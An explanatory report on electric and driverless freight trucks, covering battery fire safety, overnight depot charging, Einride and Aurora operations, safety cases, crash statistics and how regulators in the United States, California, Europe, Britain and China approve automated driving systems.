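A full or very cold battery can't accept the energy from regenerative braking, so a truck that leaves a hilltop depot fully charged must rely more on its ordinary brakes, which can overheat on a long descent. A planner with route data can send the truck out at 90% charge to leave room for this energy.

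A dispatcher whose truck needs 10 kWh more to reach the customer has a motive to draw on the battery's protected reserve. The dispatch screen should not offer that option, because the dispatcher cannot see the condition of the weakest cell and would risk a fire that endangers other road users. The main drawback of this restriction is that a faulty temperature sensor can strand a healthy truck. Fitting more than one sensor, and letting a technician clear the fault after inspecting the battery, would reduce that risk. Designers can also build in a small emergency reserve that the truck releases automatically, at low power, to get out of traffic.

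Sometimes the system should disconnect the battery at once, for instance after a severe crash or a short circuit outside the battery. Disconnection does not stop a fire inside a cell, because the burning cell produces its own heat and can ignite the cells next to it.

### Disconnection by emergency crews

Firefighters usually start by switching the vehicle off, if they can reach the control. Many vehicles also have a marked low-voltage loop or plug that opens the contactors when someone cuts or pulls it. Crews then have to wait, often for several minutes, for the remaining charge in the electronics to drain. They should never cut the orange high-voltage cables.

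The battery stays charged through all of this, and if damaged it can catch fire hours or days later, so recovery crews need to park the wreck well away from buildings. In August 2024 a Tesla Semi with a human driver left Interstate 80 in California and burned. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, firefighters used about 50,000 gallons of water to put out the fire and cool the battery, and the highway stayed closed for about 15 hours.

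If a truck has no cab, remote staff may be the only people who can tell a fire crew whether the contactors are open and how hot the battery is. They need those readings on their screens and a way to pass them to the crew.

### Battery safety rules

Three sets of rules cover most of the world's electric trucks.

| Rule | Vehicles | Timing | If one cell overheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 305a (United States) | Light and heavy cars, trucks and buses | NHTSA adopted it in December 2024, with lead time for manufacturers | Manufacturers must document how the design reduces the risk |
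| UN Regulation 100, third series of amendments (Europe and others) | Cars, buses and trucks that can exceed 25 km/h | New types from September 2023 | A warning at least five minutes before the cabin becomes dangerous |
| GB 38031-2025 (China) | Batteries for electric cars, buses and trucks | New types from July 2026, existing types a year later | A warning, and no fire or explosion for at least two hours |

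The main change for American freight is that the new standard covers heavy trucks. The older one, FMVSS 305, applied only to vehicles rated at 10,000 pounds or less. The new standard also includes tests of whether the vehicle's controls protect the battery from overcharging, excessive discharge and overheating. A separate regulation adopted with it requires manufacturers to give NHTSA standardised emergency guides and rescue sheets. Trucks built before the compliance dates don't have to meet the new standard, so a carrier buying second-hand should ask which standard a truck meets.

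The UN rule's five minutes are meant to give people time to get out. A truck travelling at 45 miles per hour covers nearly four miles in that time, enough to leave most tunnels. A driverless truck has nobody to see a dashboard warning light, so its developer has to send the alarm to the ADS and to remote staff, and ideally program the truck to avoid stopping in a tunnel or beside a fuel station. China's two hours give everyone, including the fire service, much more time. But approval tests use a new battery under set conditions, so they do not guarantee two hours from a battery that has been in a crash or had eight years of hard use.

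### Charging forty trucks overnight

Many fleets rarely need a public charger. Öko-Institut, a German research institute, found that 40% to 50% of heavy trucks in France, Germany and the UK drive less than 200 to 300 km a day, a distance an electric truck can cover on one overnight charge at its depot. The trucks at a depot have to share its grid connection.

If 40 trucks plug in at a depot at 8 p.m., leave at 6 a.m. and need 300 kWh each, the depot must supply 12,000 kWh overnight. Charging them all at once at 150 kW would draw 6 MW, but a 1.5 MW connection is enough because it can supply 15,000 kWh over the ten hours. Charging software divides the available power among the trucks, giving priority to those that leave earliest.

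Charging software also looks for cheap hours. *Accelerating the shift* (2025), from the energy policy organisation RAP, recommends network fees that vary with time, so that truck fleets use the grid when it has spare capacity. But waiting for cheap hours leaves less time to recover if the chargers fail. Suppose they fail from midnight to 3 a.m. If the trucks began charging at full power at 8 p.m., the depot is 1,500 kWh short at 6 a.m., which is what five trucks need. If the software waited until 10 p.m. for a lower price, the depot is 4,500 kWh short and 15 trucks are affected. Without the failure, the 10 p.m. start would have been just early enough to finish on time.

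A dispatcher then has to decide which trucks will be short of charge, because the choice depends on which customers can wait. Spreading the smaller shortage evenly leaves every truck 37.5 kWh below its target, so all 40 run a higher risk of stopping on the road. It is usually better to concentrate the shortage on five trucks, which can stay in the yard, charge after six and take later loads while the other 35 leave ready.

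In normal operation, too, the dispatcher should be able to move a truck up the charging order or raise its target charge, and see which other departures this delays. The depot's energy manager can decide whether to charge trucks when electricity is expensive. Neither should be able to exceed the limits of the grid connection or a truck's battery management system. If the connection contract allows it, the grid operator may be able to lower the site's limit at short notice, and the software then has to recalculate the morning's departures.

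If the data network fails but the power stays on, the chargers can keep working. Each could default to an equal share of the connection, 37.5 kW, without instructions from the server. Over ten hours, that would deliver 375 kWh to each truck, more than it needs. If chargers shut down whenever they lose contact with their server, a software fault can cause a missed delivery.

The simplest charging failure is a truck that nobody plugged in. Heavy Duty Trucking quotes an industry speaker who warned that drivers forget to do this at the end of a shift, and that smart charging systems can alert staff before they find an unusable truck the next morning. If the alert comes at 9 p.m., someone can walk across the yard and plug the truck in. The planning software should also check at about 4 a.m. whether each truck has enough charge for its first leg, while a dispatcher still has time to swap trucks.

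### Einride's driverless electric trucks

Einride operates some of the few trucks that are both electric and driverless, and they have no cab. On 15 September 2026, Einride announced that one was carrying goods from a Lidl warehouse on a public road in Germany every day, with nobody aboard, under a permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority. The company calls it the first such truck in daily operation on a German public road.

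A month earlier, IO+'s *DAF and Einride accelerate development of autonomous e-trucks* (2026) reported that no vehicle in Europe yet had Level 4 approval for public roads. Both accounts could be correct if the German permit came later, or if IO+ meant European type approval, which covers a vehicle model rather than a single operation.

In Ohio, two of the trucks carry freight between EASE Logistics warehouses in Marysville, partly on local public roads. The Trucker's *Einride and EASE Logistics now live with driverless EVs* reports that they run scheduled routes and that a remote operator monitors each truck and "can step in if needed", which could mean remote assistance or remote driving. The service is part of an $8.8 million automation project run by the transport departments of Ohio and Indiana. The departments' involvement is good outside evidence that the operation exists, but the evidence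 on its performance is weaker because the account comes largely from Einride and EASE. The companies plan to use data on miles, loads and uptime to guide expansion, and do not mention how often the remote operator intervenes.

The larger numbers come from a September announcement in which Einride (2026) said that it operates hundreds of electric trucks, expects 1,500 to 2,000 by 2028 and considers about 80% of the demand suitable for automation in the medium term. The first figure does not separate driverless trucks from those with drivers, and the others are forecasts. Einride's project with the Dutch manufacturer DAF to put the driving software into a conventional electric truck is at an early stage, with tests of the connections between the two systems scheduled for 2026 and installation of the software for 2027 (Einride, 2026).

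Short trips between warehouses suit a driverless electric truck well because the distance is known and well within the battery's range, and staff at either end can plug the truck in. These trips are weak evidence of how the truck would perform on long routes. On those routes, an electric truck with a driver can charge while the driver rests, but a driverless truck has no rest breaks, so every minute at the charger delays the freight.

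On Aurora's 1,000-mile lane from Fort Worth to Phoenix, a driverless electric truck that starts with 500 kWh and charges at 350 kW would need another 1,300 kWh on the way, adding 3.7 hours of charging to the 18.2 hours of driving. A solo driver's trip in the same truck would grow by only 1.8 hours, from 28.7 to 30.5, because the remaining charging would take place during the driver's break and overnight rest. Automation would therefore save 28% of the trip time, compared with 37% for diesel. Faster chargers would recover most of the difference.

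## How regulators check safety before and after deployment

Germany and the United States differ in who decides that a driverless truck is safe enough, and in whether that decision comes before the truck drives or after something goes wrong. Einride needed a German permit before its cabless truck could use a public road, while Aurora needed no federal approval of its driving software before it sent trucks across Texas with nobody aboard.

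### Self-certification, type approval and permits

| Method | Who decides | What the decision covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The manufacturer | Every vehicle of that design | US federal vehicle standards |
| Type approval | A government authority, before sale | Every vehicle of that design | European Union |
| Operating permit | A government authority, before use | One company's operation in stated places and conditions | California |

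Under self-certification, a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets every federal safety standard and starts selling it. NHTSA checks afterwards by testing vehicles it has bought, investigating defects and ordering recalls when needed. This works fairly well for brakes, because the standard gives a speed and a stopping distance that anyone can measure. But no federal standard yet covers how well an ADS must drive, so the developer has nothing to certify about the software. NHTSA can act only once it suspects a defect, as it did with the way Waymo's cars drove around school buses.

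Under type approval, an authority examines a vehicle's design before the vehicle is sold. The approval covers the design as examined, but driving software changes every few weeks, and a significant update may need a new approval. With a permit, the authority can oversee operation more closely because it can shrink the permitted area or withdraw the permit. Some countries combine methods. Germany, for example, requires one approval for the vehicle and another for the area where it will drive.

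The United States uses exemptions somewhat like permits for vehicles that lack the controls federal standards require. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that such exemptions now come with operating terms the agency can change as the software improves or problems appear. A driverless truck that keeps the required controls needs no exemption, so it gets no such terms. Closer federal supervision therefore depends on missing controls, even though a software error in a loaded truck at 65 miles per hour could do far more damage than one in a robotaxi.

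### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a broad claim, such as "this truck is acceptably safe on the highway between Dallas and Houston". The developer divides that claim into smaller ones until a test, an analysis or operating data can support each one. The case applies only to the stated use, so a case for a Texas highway does not cover a mountain pass in snow.

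The BUILD America 250 bill would set fairly typical requirements for manufacturers. According to FreightWaves, they would have to describe the truck's hardware and software, its operational design domain, a hazard analysis and a cybersecurity plan. They would also have to show that the truck can detect pedestrians and cyclists, recognise emergency vehicles and school buses, and bring itself to a safe stop.

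A safety case has to explain why successful tests are enough to show that a system is safe. The most useful part is often the list of assumptions, where a reviewer can look for one that would undermine the rest of the case if it were false.

### One claim, down to its weakest assumption

Suppose a developer claims that its truck stops safely after losing its main brake controller, the computer that turns a braking command into air pressure at the wheels. The numbers in this example are invented.

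| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The truck detects the failure within a fifth of a second | Engineers disable the controller in 300 tests | The controller keeps reporting normally but brakes too weakly |
| A second controller brakes the loaded truck at 3 metres per second squared | Measured stops from 65 miles per hour, wet and dry | Worn brakes or ice |
| The truck can see and steer until it stops | Tests of the backup power supply for 60 seconds | The nearest usable shoulder is farther away |
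| The cause of the first failure does not disable the second controller | Wiring diagrams, separate power supplies, separately written software | A shared weakness that nobody found |

Engineers can test the first three claims on a track. The fourth is harder to test, and the estimate of how often both systems fail depends on it. Suppose the main controller fails once in 100,000 hours of driving and the backup fails to respond once in every 10,000 times the truck needs it. If the two failures are unrelated, a truck loses both once in a billion hours. A fleet of 200 trucks driving 20 hours a day covers about 1.5 million hours a year, so a double failure would be expected once in nearly 700 years.

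Suppose that 1% of the faults that disable the main controller also disable the backup, perhaps because water gets into a shared connector or both controllers contain the same programming error. The fleet would then lose all normal braking on one truck about once every seven years. Making the backup ten times more reliable would hardly change that figure.

The weakest assumption is therefore that almost no fault disables both controllers. If the backup works in all 300 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the main controller's faults also disable the backup. Lowering that limit to 0.01%, where shared faults would matter no more than the backup's own failures, takes about 30,000 tests without a double failure. Even then, the engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of. On the road, the fleet would have about 15 real main-controller failures a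 year, which may reveal a fault the engineers missed but are too few to confirm a percentage that low.

The developer can rely less on this assumption by adding a simple valve that releases the air and lets the spring brakes clamp on. The valve shares no software with either controller. The resulting stop is rough, so the developer then has to argue that it is acceptable at that rate.

Fault detection can cause a crash. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, describes a test car from the developer Pony.ai that hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. A diagnostic check had wrongly flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's position. The automated driving system (ADS) shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A safety case for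 the brakes should therefore also cover false alarms and identify what controls the truck immediately after a shutdown.

### What federal regulators plan

In *America Leads*, a strategy dated 3 September 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation promises rules, exemptions and guidance through 2030. The strategy creates no binding obligations, as *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) points out. The most important promise is a set of minimum standards for how competently an automated driving system (ADS) drives.

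NHTSA is preparing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comments that comes before any draft rule. According to Sidley, the agency plans to identify driving competencies, which might include giving way to an ambulance, and to find ways to assess each one and "metrics to predict and to track safety outcomes" for it. In July, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate to develop a national performance standard. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists a workshop on regulating automated driving systems for 1 and 2 December.

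NHTSA also issued an advance notice in 2020, *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*, requesting comments on how to define and assess ADS safety objectively. Six years later, the agency is again at the first formal stage of rulemaking. Since the partnership runs to about 2029, a binding test before then seems unlikely.

Competency tests are also inherently hard to design. If NHTSA publishes the exact scenarios, developers can tune their software to pass them. If it varies the scenarios, two trucks may face tests of different difficulty, and a manufacturer can't be sure in advance that its vehicle complies, though self-certification depends on knowing this.

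In late June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its main plan for outside review, the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). The January 2025 proposal was for a voluntary national programme. Applicants would have had to obtain independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases, and report publicly. In its withdrawal notice, NHTSA cited a re-evaluation, the comments it received and "subsequent progress on other ADS initiatives".

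The loss is limited because the developers with the weakest evidence could have stayed out of the voluntary programme. Within a month, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for another voluntary programme, this time with power to override state laws, and for mandatory safety management systems. So the department does not seem to object to voluntary programmes as such.

### What crash reports can show

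For now, the main federal check after deployment is a standing order that requires companies to report crashes involving an ADS. Before NHTSA issued the order in 2021, it learned of such crashes haphazardly, from news reports, police referrals or companies that volunteered the information. An amendment in force since June 2025 ended the reporting requirement for some kinds of crash that had seldom led to follow-up. NHTSA says most crashes the order previously covered must still be reported.

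The order can alert investigators to a pattern, but it doesn't produce a crash rate because the reports don't include miles driven. The California briefing lists 927 reported crashes in the preceding 12 months. It also lists 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths since 2021. A growing fleet could report more crashes every year even if its cars were becoming safer.

NHTSA can amend or end its crash-reporting order without the full process that a regulation requires. A rule to make crash reporting permanent is on the federal agenda, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), and the BUILD America 250 bill would require such a rule for trucks.

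### The BUILD America 250 bill

The House transportation committee approved this bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, according to Peters and colleagues. Their headline begins "House Passes", but Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) confirms that the full House never voted on the bill. Congress instead expected to extend the existing highway law, which was due to expire on 11 December.

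Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, but their provisions may well return. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee, has said he will not start from scratch, according to Streetsblog USA.

The bill, as the committee approved it, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for automated trucks. A manufacturer would then certify its own truck through a safety case. The safety case would have to show, in the wording Sidley quotes, "an equivalent or greater level of safety" compared with a human-driven commercial vehicle. The manufacturer would decide whether its truck meets that test, and the bill would not require the department to approve each safety case before the truck drives.

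The bill would also require remote drivers, remote assistants who perform part of the driving task, and dispatchers of driverless trucks to work in the United States. This would make it easier for American inspectors to check their licences, training and working hours, but it would not guarantee better answers from remote assistants, as the Austin school bus error showed. The rule is for commercial vehicles and would generally not affect Waymo's robotaxi assistants in the Philippines.

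The bill would require a human operator aboard vehicles carrying placarded hazardous loads, such as the 40,000 pounds of flammable paint in the earlier dispatch example, and vehicles carrying mainly minors, such as school buses. After a crash involving hazardous cargo, an uninjured operator could warn people nearby and give firefighters the shipping papers. On a school bus, the operator could lead children out and keep them off the road, which a remote assistant cannot do.

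Lockridge reports that in December 2025 federal hazardous-materials officials sought comments on whether a truck with no one aboard could send its location and cargo details to emergency responders itself. If that proved reliable in crashes that damage the truck's power and antennas, it would weaken the case for the human-aboard rule for freight, but not for school buses.

Under the bill, the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck would take on the duties that a human driver has while driving. But FreightWaves notes that the bill creates no new right to sue, so courts would still decide who pays after a crash.

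### California's permits for heavy trucks

California barred driverless vehicles above 10,000 pounds from its roads until 28 April 2026. Its new rules allow heavy trucks in stages and require a set driving distance before each of the last two stages.

| Stage | Miles needed first | Miles that must be in California |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None | None |
| Testing without a driver | 500,000 with a driver | 100,000 |
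| Commercial deployment | Another 500,000 without a driver | 100,000 |

Lighter vehicles need only 50,000 miles with a driver. Trucks that carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads or household removals are excluded from every stage. Ten trucks that each cover 100,000 miles a year would finish the first 500,000 miles in six months, so a well-funded developer could meet the requirement fairly easily.

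The manufacturer must also describe how the truck reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it comes to a controlled stop if the ADS can't reach one. Remote staff must be able to immobilise the truck. California requires remote drivers of heavy trucks to keep to the ordinary hours-of-service limits, while federal law leaves open whether they must. The DMV accepts foreign driving licences, so remote staff may work abroad, and California is more permissive on this than the federal bill.

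Until April, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also impose smaller sanctions, such as cutting a fleet's size, hours or area, or requiring a person in the vehicle. These should make it easier for the DMV to act early. In 2023, when Cruise's robotaxis were blocking streets and emergency crews, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

Companies must now report their mileage, system failures and immobilised vehicles, a clear improvement on federal reporting. But the definitions have gaps. An immobilisation counts only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it away. At most about 60 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout would have counted, because in the other cases the cars started driving again by themselves.

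The rule on hard braking may miss trucks in a similar way. During testing, a company must report when a vehicle brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more. Cars can easily brake harder than that, but the federal brake standard only requires a typical loaded tractor to stop from 60 miles per hour within 250 feet, an average deceleration of about 4.7 metres per second squared. A truck could brake hard enough to endanger the traffic behind it without triggering a report. A lower threshold for heavy vehicles would fix this.

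The Teamsters union in California sued the DMV in August over the new regulations, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026). The industry argues that driverless trucks will save lives and relieve a driver shortage, while critics say the trucks are dangerous and will eliminate jobs.

### Approval in Europe, Britain and China

| Place | Stage | If the system cannot continue | Human role |
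|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Type approval available since 2022 | The vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition itself | A remote operator may assist but not drive |
| Great Britain | Act passed in 2024; main scheme planned for late 2027 | The vehicle must stay safe if a user ignores a request to take over | A licensed operator must respond to problems when nobody aboard is responsible |
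| China | National standard in preparation; limited approvals and pilots | The system must detect its own failure and reduce the risk | Trucks generally need a safety officer aboard; robotaxis may have a remote one |

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 requires the approval authority to audit the manufacturer's safety management, examine its safety analysis and test the vehicle. The manufacturer must keep reporting after approval. The regulation at first covered only small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. In March 2025 the European Commission said it would allow unlimited numbers, one use case at a time.

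United Nations negotiators have also worked on common ADS rules, with one version for countries that use type approval and another for those that rely on self-certification. Fischer notes that NHTSA has been helping to develop the second, a global technical regulation due in 2026. Shared requirements would spare developers some duplicate work, but they would not determine who judges the safety evidence.

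Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher safety standard than the American bill. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is harder to achieve than matching an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers. The Act makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, protects the user from prosecution for the driving while the automation is on, and makes it a crime for the company to give false safety information. The government aims to bring the main scheme into force in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow passenger pilots from spring 2026, under separate permits.

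China's industry ministry released a draft mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems for comment in early 2026. The country already approves some vehicles under a pilot scheme, including the first two Level 3 cars in December 2025. One is approved for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h and the other for speeds up to 80 km/h, each on named roads. Transport ministry guidelines from 2023 allow one remote safety officer to supervise at most three driverless taxis. Waymo reportedly has about one assistant for every 36 cars, although the assistants' job may differ from that of China's safety officers. A limit like China's would remove much of the saving from having no driver.

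### Why a clean record proves little about deaths

Aurora said its trucks had driven 250,000 miles without a driver by January 2026, with no collision attributed to its system. At the national rate of roughly 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million truck miles, human-driven trucks would average about 0.004 fatal crashes over that distance, so they would almost certainly have covered it without a fatal crash too.

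As with Aurora's ten hours of beacon use, a crash-free record gives only an upper limit on the crash rate. At 95% confidence, that limit is about three divided by the number of miles driven.

| Miles without a fatal crash | Fatal crashes expected at the human rate | Highest rate the record still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.004 | About 700 times the human rate |
| 1 million (both California steps) | 0.017 | About 176 times |
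| 10 million | 0.17 | About 18 times |
| 176 million | 3 | The human rate |

Aurora's trucks have not driven enough miles to rule out that they are 700 times as deadly as other trucks. Nobody thinks they are, but the reasons come from Aurora's tests and engineering. Two hundred trucks driving 20 hours a day at 55 miles per hour would need just over two years to cover 176 million miles. The software would change many times during that period, and each change would make the older miles a little less relevant.

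Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet of autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The EU regulation suggests a stricter target of one death per ten million hours of operation. Checking that on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 20 years for a fleet of 200 trucks.

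Less serious crashes are more frequent, so comparing their rates gives a result sooner. Police record very roughly 1.6 crashes of any severity per million truck miles. At that rate, a human-driven truck has about a two-in-three chance of driving 250,000 miles without a police-recorded crash, so that distance is weak evidence of a better record. Two million miles without one would be reasonable evidence. Highways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so a fair comparison for highway driving needs a highway crash rate and more miles.

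National figures include crashes that the truck did not cause, so a developer that counts only crashes "attributed" to its trucks will look better against them. A fair comparison either counts every crash in both sets of figures or relies on an outsider to assign blame in both.

Robotaxis have driven far more miles. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than they estimated for human drivers in the same cities. The researchers work for Waymo, but others can check their crash counts against the public reports. The study is good evidence about serious injuries in robotaxi crashes. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, since human drivers would cause fewer than one in that distance at the national average, and it provides no direct evidence about a 36-tonne truck on a highway.

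Independent work is scarcer and less conclusive. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), of the University of Central Florida, compared crashes involving about 2,100 vehicles with automated or driver-assistance systems and about 35,000 human-driven vehicles. They concluded that automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning. The study lacked mileage for each condition, so its data mainly show how the mix of crashes differs. A robotaxi company that does most of its driving at dusk would have more dusk crashes even if its cars drove safely in those conditions.

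### The case for and against self-certification

Developers know their software far better than any agency does, and they can correct a fault in days. An authority that had to approve each update could delay a fix that prevents crashes. Self-certification also leaves responsibility clearly with the manufacturer, which can't claim after a crash that the government approved the design. It also spares NHTSA from needing enough specialists to examine every truck before it drives.

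Type approval has failed too. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed European approval tests for years with software that detected the test and cut emissions only while it ran. An ADS is much more complicated than an engine controller, so a fixed set of official tests could give false assurance that it is safe.

The main objection is that the company that profits from an early launch also judges whether the evidence is good enough. In the brake example, a developer under pressure could write down 0.01% for shared faults instead of 1%, and nobody outside the company would know. This is less of a problem with self-certified brakes, because NHTSA can buy a truck and measure its stopping distance, but a one-in-a-billion failure is too rare to measure this way.

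Regulators that issue permits still depend on companies to be honest. California revoked Cruise's driverless permit in 2023 after claims that the company had stopped a video before the part showing its car dragging a pedestrian. But because Cruise needed a permit, the state could take its driverless cars off the road quickly without first proving a defect.

Opinion on the American bill is similarly divided. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (2026) supports it, including the framework for automated trucks. Streetsblog USA, a site that campaigns for safer streets, says it would speed the rollout of "untested AVs". Streetsblog overlooks that driverless trucks already run with no federal safety case, so the bill would add a requirement. The criticism is stronger against another part of the bill, which would extend to automated trucks the federal power to set aside state truck-safety rules.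 If federal officials used that power against California's permits before a strong national standard existed, a manufacturer's own judgement could replace the state's.

An independent assessor would address much of the objection without requiring an agency to approve every update. The developer would still write the safety case, but an assessor it could not overrule would examine the assumptions and review them again only when a change affected them. The developer usually pays the assessor, which is a weakness, but regulators could choose the assessor or publish the findings. AV STEP would have tested a voluntary version of this approach.
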